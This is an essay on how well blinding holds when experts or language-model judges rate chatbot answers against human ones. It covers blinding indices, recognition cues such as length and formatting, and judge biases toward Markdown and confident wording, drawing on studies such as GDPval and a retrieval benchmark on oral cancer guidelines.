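A blinding index can be calculated by subtracting wrong guesses from right ones and dividing by the total number of answers, including "don't know". It is 1 if everyone guesses right, 0 if right and wrong guesses balance, and −1 if everyone guesses wrong. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues apply it to a 2023 trial in which cardiologists guessed whether an AI or a sonographer, a specialist in ultrasound scans, had made an initial interpretation. For the AI's interpretations, the cardiologists were right 557 times, wrong 427 times, and answered "don't know"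 756 times. The index is (557 − 427) / 1,740, or 0.07. For the sonographers' interpretations, it is (573 − 418) / 1,755, or 0.09. By a common rule of thumb, blinding is good enough if the index is between −0.2 and 0.2.

The James index combines both sources in one number between 0 and 1, where 1 means perfect blinding:

James index = [1 + D + (1 − D) × (W − E) / E] / 2

Here D is the share of all answers that were "don't know", W is the share of definite guesses that were wrong, and E is the share of definite guesses that would have been wrong if the guesses were unrelated to the source. The original formula gives wrong guesses a weight of 0.5, which cancels out when there are only two sources. For the cardiologists, D was 0.435, W was 0.428 and E was 0.500, so the index is 0.68. Researchers usually count anything above 0.5 as successful blinding.

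Petroff and colleagues propose a simpler index, which is the share of source A's texts that people attribute to A minus the share of source B's texts that people attribute to A. If A is a chatbot and B is a person, this is *a* − *h*, which determines how far a belief about the source distorts the gap in scores. The table compares the three indices. Its last column splits "don't know" answers evenly between the sources, which makes *a* − *h* the average of the two Bang indices.

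| Pattern of guesses | James | Bang, source A | Bang, source B | *a* − *h* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone says "don't know" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Everyone is wrong | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Half are right and half are wrong | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Half are right and half say "don't know" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AI against sonographers | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
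| Real against sham acupuncture | 0.44 | 1.00 | −0.81 | 0.10 |

When each source supplies the same number of texts, the James index gives a perfect score for blinding if everyone guesses wrong. But Arandjelović (2012) points out in *A New Framework for Interpreting the Outcomes* that people who are consistently wrong must have noticed a real difference and misread it. If the essay grader who got all seven answers wrong had the usual five from students and two from the chatbot, the grader's James index would be about 0.84, which usually counts as a success. The index is also the same, 0.50, for people who guess by tossing a coin and people who guess only some of the time but are always right when they do.

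The acupuncture trial shows why a single Bang index can mislead. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture believed it was real, but so did 19 of the 21 who had the sham treatment. The two groups' beliefs hardly differed, although the index for the first group alone would suggest that blinding had failed completely.

The Bang index for a chatbot's messages can also be zero even when participants label them AI more often than they label human messages AI. In the weight-loss study's second round, participants labeled half of the chatbot's messages AI, which gives an index of zero, but only about 28% of the human coach's. The difference between the two rates, *a* − *h*, was about 0.22. If participants rated each message they thought was AI half a point lower, the chatbot's average rating would have dropped about 0.11 points relative to the coach's.

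Cutoffs such as 0.2 are arbitrary, and Arandjelović objects that one person's answer can decide whether a trial passes. A researcher who knows *a* − *h* can compare it with the chatbot's lead instead of using a cutoff. A difference of 0.22 may be harmless if the chatbot leads by two points but serious if it leads by a tenth of a point. The James index remains useful for studies with three or more sources, where the other two are not easy to apply.

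### Surgeons who were right 98.5% of the time

Vollmer and colleagues tested their blinding in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* and found that it had failed almost completely. The study was about retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant passages and gives them to a model along with the question. They wrote 50 questions based on the German guideline for treating oral cancer and asked six systems each question three times. One was a custom version of ChatGPT that could consult the guideline, another could search the scientific literature, and the other four relied only on their training.

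Three experts in oral and facial surgery scored the 900 answers. They saw code letters instead of the systems' names, and the researchers told them not to try to identify the systems. The custom ChatGPT averaged 3.80 out of 5 for accuracy, the literature system 3.50, and the others 2.54 to 2.86.

The custom ChatGPT cited its sources in 89.3% of its answers, while the other systems did so in 6.0% to 25.3%. The code letters may have made recognition easier. If a letter always stands for the same system, a rater who recognises the system behind one answer can identify it in every other answer with that letter. The EQUATOR Network warns against fixed codes in drug trials for the same reason.

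Vollmer and colleagues then ran a better experiment in which five models answered the 50 questions both with and without passages from the guideline. A program deleted every answer's citations and any mention of the guideline's version or of the passages the model had received. The researchers audited the deletions, checked 50 answers by hand, and found no change to the clinical content.

The same three experts scored the cleaned answers and then guessed whether each model had had access to the guideline. They made 1,498 guesses about 500 answers and were right 98.5% of the time. Subtracting the share of incorrect guesses from the share of correct ones gives an index of 0.985 − 0.015, or 0.97. This is roughly equal to *a* − *h* because half of the answers came from each condition. If the experts gave a bonus for guideline access, almost all of it would therefore have been included in the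 measured gap.

Vollmer and colleagues blame leftover surface cues. They also suspect that experts could recognise the answers based on the guideline because they were better grounded and more complete. If so, cleaning could not have hidden the source without making the answers worse.

However, at least one strong cue remained, the length of the answers. Answers averaged 264 words with the guideline and 484 without it, and the guideline answer was longer in only 4% of pairs. Anyone who saw both versions side by side could have identified the guideline answer about 96% of the time by picking the shorter one. The experts judged answers individually, which would make length a less reliable cue, but it could still have helped them a lot. Vollmer and colleagues measured length to check whether their automated judge simply rewarded long answers, not to test the blinding.

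The experts' scores agreed closely, with a reliability of 0.965 out of 1, but this isn't evidence that they were unbiased. If three people all recognise the guideline answers and each adds half a point, they will still agree with one another, and the gap will be half a point too large. The custom ChatGPT's average score also rose from 3.80 in the first round to 4.78 in the second. The researchers consider this consistent with bias from the experts' expectations, so they compared scores only within the second round.

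Because the blinding had failed, Vollmer and colleagues based their causal claim on evidence other than the experts' scores, starting with the retrieval logs, which record the passages each model received. The search's top five passages included the right part of the guideline 92% of the time. The share of answers with a citation matching those passages rose from 0% without retrieval to between 51% and 89% with it, depending on the model. These figures don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they can't show that the answers became more accurate. The researchers acknowledge that a model that never received the passages couldn't have cited them.

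An automated judge, Claude Sonnet 5, measured accuracy by comparing each cleaned answer with a reference answer. It found false or invented claims in 42% of the answers without the guideline and 4% of those with it. Its accuracy scores rose by 0.64 points with the guideline, and the experts' scores by 0.61.

This close match might mean only that the judge shared the experts' bias, because Vollmer and colleagues had checked the judge against the same experts who could recognise the source. The judge also read the same text, with the same leftover cues. The researchers therefore gave more weight to the judge's count of false claims than to its accuracy scores, which are more subjective.

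One result suggests that bias wasn't the only cause of the higher scores. A constant bonus for guideline access should raise every model's score equally, but the judge's scores rose by 0.94 points for Mistral and only 0.30 for GPT-5. This difference may instead reflect GPT-5's smaller room for improvement, since it already scored 4.18 out of 5 without the guideline.

### What can a small guess test rule out?

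Ozcan and Allaf (2026), in *Response Quality of AI-Generated Answers to Orthodontic Patient Concerns*, concluded the opposite about their own study, that "the blind held during scoring". Three orthodontists scored 312 answers from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in English or Turkish. Afterwards, each orthodontist saw a random sample of 30 answers and named the model or chose "unsure". They were right 42%, 38% and 47% of the time, compared with the 33% that Ozcan and Allaf took to be chance.

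The figures of 42% and 38% can't be right if each is out of 30, because eleven correct guesses would be 37%, twelve would be 40% and thirteen would be 43%. Perhaps the percentages exclude the "unsure" answers, which would make the test even smaller than it appears. For example, 42% could be 11 out of 26.

The 33% is also doubtful. The researchers excluded 48 of Gemini's Turkish answers because they broke off partway, which left 120 answers each from Claude and GPT-4o but only 72 from Gemini. An orthodontist who always said "Claude" would have been right about 38% of the time on average. But if "unsure" counted as wrong, someone guessing would score below 33%.

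If each orthodontist made 30 guesses, together they were right about 38 times out of 90, or 42%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 32% to 53%. The test therefore can't rule out either pure guessing or recognition half of the time.

An overall percentage can also hide recognition of one model. Gemini's English answers averaged 547 words, about twice as long as Claude's 265 and GPT-4o's 288. An orthodontist who recognised every English Gemini answer and guessed at random among the three models for the rest would be right about 46% of the time, close to what the orthodontists scored. Recognising Gemini would matter because it had the highest average in English, though its lead disappeared when Ozcan and Allaf adjusted for length. A table of guesses for each model would show whether the orthodontists recognised Gemini.

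Jiang and colleagues drew a more cautious conclusion from a smaller test. Two doctors each saw 20 answers, four from each of five chatbots, and identified the right chatbot in 11 of 40 guesses. That is 27.5%, against 20% by chance, with a confidence interval from 14.6% to 43.9%. The researchers found no consistent evidence of recognition but said they couldn't rule out some. Their caution was justified, because the top of the interval is more than twice the chance rate. The same caution applies to the 50% result for the rewritten research ideas.

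When accuracy is near 50%, the margin of error is about 100 divided by the square root of the number of guesses, in percentage points. Thirty guesses give a margin of about 18 points either way, 100 give 10, and 400 give 5. The real margin will usually be wider, because guesses from the same rater are not independent.

Many researchers admit that style may have revealed the source but don't report asking raters to guess it. In *Evaluating search-enabled large language model interfaces for mpox public health consultation*, raters saw six chatbots' answers to 52 questions under fixed labels and in an unshuffled order, so they could learn each chatbot's style as they went. The researchers removed the labels and randomised the order when they later re-examined the unsafe answers. Zhong and colleagues, who studied vascular surgery answers, and Cicek and colleagues, who studied heart attack emergencies,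 also acknowledge that raters may have recognised the source. These admissions don't show how often raters did so.

### Do guesses reflect tells or quality?

Medical researchers have argued for years about whether to test blinding at all. *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials* (Webster, Bishop and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with two patients who both guess that they are taking a real antidepressant. One recognises a dry mouth as a side effect and then feels better because of the belief, so this guess points to a fault in the blinding. The other feels better first and concludes that the pill must be real, so this guess does not point to a fault.

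The best-known critic of testing whether blinding held was Dave Sackett, who called it "a mug's game". His example was a stroke prevention trial that compared aspirin with another drug, sulfinpyrazone. The doctors had a hunch that sulfinpyrazone would work better, so they assumed that patients who did well were taking it, but aspirin was more effective. Their guesses reflected this hunch and the patients' health, so it would have been a mistake to treat them as a simple measure of blinding. The statistician Stephen Senn went further and argued that a successful trial should have "unblinding through efficacy", because the effects of a drug that works are obvious.

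The 2001 version of the CONSORT guidelines recommended measuring whether blinding had worked. *CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Schulz, Altman and Moher, 2010) dropped that item, and the 2025 version hasn't restored it. The EQUATOR Network explains that patients and doctors often know how the treatment turned out by the time anyone asks them, so their guesses about which treatment was given may come from the result. Researchers who test blinding should report everything they find, along with its limits.

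Webster and colleagues think this dismisses testing too quickly. Testing can show whether beliefs about the treatment differ between the groups. Such a difference could distort the results even if the beliefs are mistaken, and without one, beliefs can't explain the gap in results.

For text ratings, I would judge whether blinding held by when the rater formed a belief about who wrote the answer, because the outcome is the rater's own opinion of that answer.

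When raters are asked to guess which answers came from a chatbot, a correct guess shows that bias was possible but doesn't measure it. One rater may suspect the source while reading a chatbot's weak answer, mark it down further, and exaggerate a real difference. Another may not think about the source until asked, then guess correctly because they had given the answer a low score, in which case the guess can't have biased the score.

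Analysing only the people who didn't recognise the source could bias the result. Webster and colleagues describe a trial of vitamin C for colds in which the vitamin pills tasted sour and the placebo tasted sweet. Vitamin C seemed to help overall, but not among the participants who remained blinded. Webster and colleagues see this as a good reason to measure blinding, and it may be. But people whose colds cleared up quickly may have been more likely to guess that they were taking vitamin C, and excluding them would hide a real benefit.

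Arandjelović's method keeps every participant and compares those who made the same guess. In a text study, this would mean comparing the chatbot and human answers that raters thought were human, then comparing those they thought were a chatbot's. The method needs no cutoff, but it can mislead when raters base their guesses on quality. Suppose 40 of a chatbot's 100 answers are bad, compared with 20 of a doctor's 100, and raters attribute every bad answer to the chatbot and every good one to the doctor. The answers they think are human would then all be good and the rest all bad, so neither comparison would show that the chatbot gave twice as many bad answers.

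Matching also needs enough wrong guesses. Vollmer and colleagues' experts made only about 22, and the Hannover raters hardly made any.

### Separating tells from quality

The easiest approach is to ask raters why they made each guess, as Webster and colleagues recommend. This can reveal a specific cue that broke the blinding, such as a stray asterisk. But people often misjudge which cues they relied on, and answers such as "it just sounded like ChatGPT" are too vague to help much.

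Researchers can also hide the words. Sun and colleagues did this for a classifier by replacing every word with "xxx" and keeping the Markdown. People who haven't rated the answers could try to identify the source of text masked this way. If they succeed, the layout must reveal it, because they can't judge the quality of medical advice without the words. Cutting every sample to the same number of lines would remove most of the information about length.

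A third design keeps the wording of a doctor's answer but adds a chatbot's headings and bullet points. This is similar to the active placebo sometimes used in drug research, which causes a side effect such as a dry mouth without treating the disease. Suppose raters label 30% of the doctor's plain answers as AI, but 55% of the same answers with the added layout. The layout accounts for the extra 25 percentage points.

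Researchers can test whether quality reveals the source by comparing answers that are equally good. Vollmer and colleagues could limit their analysis to pairs in which both answers fully matched the guideline. If the experts still identified the source correctly about 98% of the time, better content couldn't be the main reason.

None of these designs measures how much recognition changed the scores. To estimate that, researchers also need *d*, the bonus or penalty raters give an answer because of its believed source, which they can measure in a label-swapping experiment with similar raters. Multiplying *d* by *a* − *h* from the guess test gives the likely error. In Vollmer and colleagues' study, a 0.2-point bonus for guideline access would account for about 0.19 points of the experts' 0.61-point gap. Accounting for the whole gap would require a bonus of about 0.63 points.

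## When should formatting be left in?

Researchers should leave formatting in when readers will receive the answer in that form and the study measures how well it serves them. They should remove it when the study tests a doctor's or a chatbot's knowledge, or when the answer will later get a different layout.

### The delivered answer or only its content?

The argument for judging an answer as delivered is that people see its content and layout together, as a patient does when reading a message on a screen. Some kinds of work depend so heavily on layout that raters would be scoring a different product without it, as they would if a slide deck were turned into plain paragraphs. Removing formatting can also damage the advice, as in the sprained ankle example.

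One reason to judge content alone is that layout is easy to change. One sentence in a prompt removes nearly all of a chatbot's Markdown, and a doctor can add bullet points in a minute. A hospital that pastes every reply into its own template will discard the chatbot's layout, so a score that rewards the layout won't help it choose. Polish can also distract people from mistakes. Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated long answers with major errors above short correct ones, and patients might do the same.

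Leaving the layout in can help raters recognize chatbot text, which lets their opinions of chatbots affect their scores more. If the study is about the quality of the work, that effect is an error, even when the researcher wants layout to count. Those opinions can matter in a study that tries to predict patients' reactions to a chatbot. Patients usually know when they're using one, so such a study might do better with truthful labels than with blinding.

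### GDPval, a test of finished work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose to judge work as delivered. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. The tasks involve producing work such as spreadsheets, slide decks and legal documents, and the main results come from 220 of them. Professionals from the relevant occupation saw the request, any reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the pieces. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

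Patwardhan and colleagues removed the models' names from file names but left style and content alone, to keep the samples as they were. They acknowledge that experts may have worked out the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers don't report asking the experts to guess each sample's source. Epoch AI, a research group, is less careful in describing the experts as ranking the work "without knowing which is which".

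Leaving Grok's name in a report preserves a real fault, since a client would probably object to an author that calls itself Grok, but it also reveals the source. The researchers could have deleted the name before the ranking and reported separately how often it appeared.

Formatting clearly counted as part of quality in GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the human professional's. It stood out for document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude won 14% of comparisons on plain text, against GPT-5's 22%, but 45% to 48% on PDF, Excel and PowerPoint files. Layout may not explain all of the difference between file types, since the plain-text tasks tended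 to come from different occupations.

The researchers ran Claude through its own user interface so that it could use a new file-creation feature, which may explain some of its success with layout. This is fair in a test of delivered work, because customers get the feature too, but it makes the result weaker evidence about the underlying model.

Patwardhan and colleagues then tried to fix GPT-5's formatting with a longer prompt that instructed it to turn its files into images, look for cut-off or overlapping text, and correct any faults before submitting. GPT-5 inspected its work this way in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

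A client would be right to prefer a PDF without black squares, so most people would call this an improvement in quality. But the 5 points can't be credited to layout alone, because the prompt also asked for less padding and for a check that the files matched the request. It also banned emojis, unusual bullet points and a special hyphen because they display badly on some computers. Those characters are tells, and so were the black squares for any expert who had seen a few of GPT-5's files. Some of the gain may have come from experts recognising GPT-5 less often.

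Nobody knows how much recognition affected the win rates. In Haverals and Martin's experiment with literary styles, truthful labels cut GPT-4's share of choices by 7.5 percentage points. Results on literary style are a poor guide to how accountants judge spreadsheets, but a shift of that size would exceed the gain from the formatting prompt.

### Showing some raters a cleaned version

A study can answer both questions by randomly assigning each rater to either the original answers or cleaned copies, with the chatbot's and the human's answers cleaned by the same rules. Teo and colleagues came close to this with their hospital reports, but the same two reviewers scored both versions and may have remembered some of the reports.

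Suppose a study of a chatbot and a doctor produces these invented scores out of 5:

| | Original answers | Cleaned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Doctor | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Gap | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The chatbot leads by 0.7 points as delivered and by 0.4 with the formatting removed, so 0.3 points of its lead depended on formatting. The second figure is closer to a comparison of content, although length and wording still differ. The doctor's score also fell slightly without formatting, perhaps because a few of the doctor's line breaks had helped.

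The 0.3 points could come from taste. Perhaps raters simply like bold type and lists, and the chatbot used more of them.

Recognition alone could also produce every number in the table. Suppose raters don't care about bold type but add half a point whenever they think they're reading a chatbot. Suppose also that they attribute 90% of the chatbot's original answers and 30% of the doctor's to a chatbot, but only 10% of each after cleaning. Cleaning then lowers the chatbot's score by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4 and the doctor's by 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1.

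Most experiments on attribution bias found a penalty for chatbots rather than a bonus. If these raters take off half a point instead, recognition shrinks the chatbot's lead in the original answers by 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.3. The formatting must then have added 0.6 points to the lead for the net effect to be 0.3. If it had added only 0.3, the two effects would have cancelled out. The lead would have been 0.4 in both versions, and a researcher might have concluded that formatting made no difference.

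Two more groups of raters could help separate these explanations. One group would score the originals and the other the cleaned copies, but both would know who wrote each answer. Cleaning can't change what they believe about the source, so any change in the gap must have another cause.

| What raters do | Fall in the gap after cleaning, source hidden | Fall in the gap after cleaning, source known |
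|---|---|---|
| Like the formatting and don't care about the source | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Favour chatbots and don't care about the formatting | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Like the formatting but mark chatbots down | 0.3 | 0.6 |

This works only if knowing the source doesn't change how much raters like the formatting. It also doesn't separate taste from usefulness. To test whether a list is useful, the researcher could ask people to find the dose and record how long they take and how often they get it wrong. Removing formatting carelessly could also change the gap by damaging the advice.

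The design also needs many ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point and each of the four averages rests on 100 independent ratings, each gap has a margin of error of about 0.28 points. The difference between the two gaps has a margin of about 0.39, so a fall of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 400 ratings per average, that margin drops to about 0.2. Adding the groups who know the source would double the total number of ratings. Many of the medical studies had only two or three raters, so they couldn't have used this design without recruiting far more people.

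### Checking facts and asking narrower questions

Some studies can avoid the problem by checking what an answer achieves. The *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, describes several such tests that the company runs. In AutomationBench-AA, models carry out tasks in simulated versions of business software such as Gmail and Salesforce. A program then checks whether the right changes happened, and a model that breaks one of a task's rules scores zero on it. In AA-AnalystAgent, models answer questions about data with only a number or a label, which leaves no room for bullet points. The retrieval logs that Vollmer and colleagues fell back on are similar evidence because they don't depend on anyone's taste.

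No program can check whether a reply comforted someone, and a test that ignores layout also misses any help the layout gave readers. A study of answers as users receive them would do better to measure what people do after reading them, such as whether patients take their tablets correctly.

Another approach replaces the overall score with narrower questions. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* does this for 91 office tasks. Language-model judges check each piece of work against pass-or-fail requirements, such as whether it reaches the right conclusion. They then compare it with another model's work twice, once on analysis and once on presentation. A model with beautiful slides and weak reasoning can therefore do well on presentation without automatically doing well on analysis. But Artificial Analysis combines all three results into its headline rating, so readers interested only in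 content need the separate results.

Narrow questions don't fully prevent layout from affecting the other scores, and separate accuracy ratings didn't significantly help Wu and Aji's crowd workers. Specific checks probably help more than broad ones. For instance, Teo and colleagues' completeness checklist seemed less sensitive to headings than their general quality scale.

A narrower question can also make a loss easier to interpret. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to reassess GPT-5's losing work, the most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". The experts rated the work bad or catastrophic about 29% of the time, and preferred GPT-5's version after all 23% of the time. A client who needs usable work by a deadline would care more about these figures than about the win rate.

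Polished work can still contain invented facts, so Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, adds an audit. One language model lists claims that contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, and another tries to rebut each finding. If even one serious invention is left after this check, the task scores zero. Artificial Analysis reports that legal experts in studies by the company Harvey named invented claims as a main reason for choosing between two otherwise thorough answers. Experts who check the facts may therefore be harder to impress with layout.

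### Automated judges and the later GDPval

Human experts are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models as judges. Patwardhan and colleagues trained a judge based on GPT-5 that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between the experts themselves. But a judge can agree with people because both favour neat layout. The judge also agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which the researchers link to evidence that models favour their own answers.

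GDPval-AA v2.1, Artificial Analysis' version of the benchmark, uses only automated judges and compares models with one another rather than with people. Each pair of submissions is judged by one of three models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Opus 5. The judge sees the submissions labeled A and B in random order, with documents supplied as both text and images. Artificial Analysis does not describe any step that removes stylistic clues or model names from the files.

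The letters may do little to hide a text's source from such a judge, since Desai and colleagues found that current models can often name a text's developer. Using judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic helps to balance any favouritism between those companies. But if every judge favoured its own company's models, those from DeepSeek or Meta would be at a disadvantage because neither company has a judge on the panel.

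In *WorkFactory*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with recognition through the judge's instructions. They trained models to do office work and used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to compare the results on GDPval's tasks. They gave the judge the rule "Never infer model identity from style, filenames, metadata, or self-description", and also asked it to consider professional quality and look at images of the finished documents. In principle this is the right distinction, because a judge can treat layout as part of quality without treating it as evidence of who did the work.

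It is less clear whether a judge can follow the rule. Zeng and colleagues don't report running the judge without it. After calibration, their ratings came within 40 points of Artificial Analysis' for nine of the ten models they checked, but two judges would also agree if they favoured the same models. Researchers could test this directly by adding a false signature, such as Claude's name, to one submission and checking whether the verdict changes, both with the rule and without it.

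A judge may favour a particular layout even if it never considers who or what wrote the text. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. Each model's score is the share of its verdicts for Markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no preference and 1 means it always chose Markdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Asking the models to reason step by step before judging lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only to 0.60 and Claude's to 0.49.

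Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every model except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the models were biased, not just responding to better readability. That is plausible for the models near 97%, but the human figure comes from only 60 judgments and has a margin of error of about 13 points, and other readers might like Markdown more. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same format before an automated judge sees them, or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but didn't test such an instruction on its own. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, a 2026 study of automated judges, cites experiments by Chen and colleagues (2024) in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both human and language-model judges.

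Newer judges also react to wording. In *Style over Substance? Linguistic Bias in LLM-Based Peer Review* (Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote a more confident and a more cautious version of each of 504 machine-learning papers, with instructions to keep the scientific content. Six models then reviewed each version separately. All six favored the confident version more often, from 1.3 times as often as the cautious one for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 7 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet would have accepted only the confident version for 21.0% of the papers and only the cautious version for 2.8%. Rewriting the papers to resemble native or non-native English made little difference.

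Vasu and colleagues also had the models review the original papers, which helps show where the gap came from. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions differed much more from the originals, with 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5. Hedging can also change a paper's claims as well as its style. "This treatment may help" is weaker than "this treatment helps", so a reviewer could have a good reason to score it lower.

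If one chatbot tells a patient "this is probably a sprain" and another says "this is a sprain", an automated judge may prefer the second answer even after the researcher has removed all the Markdown. Deleting "probably" would make the answers match, but it would also remove a doubt the patient may need to know about.
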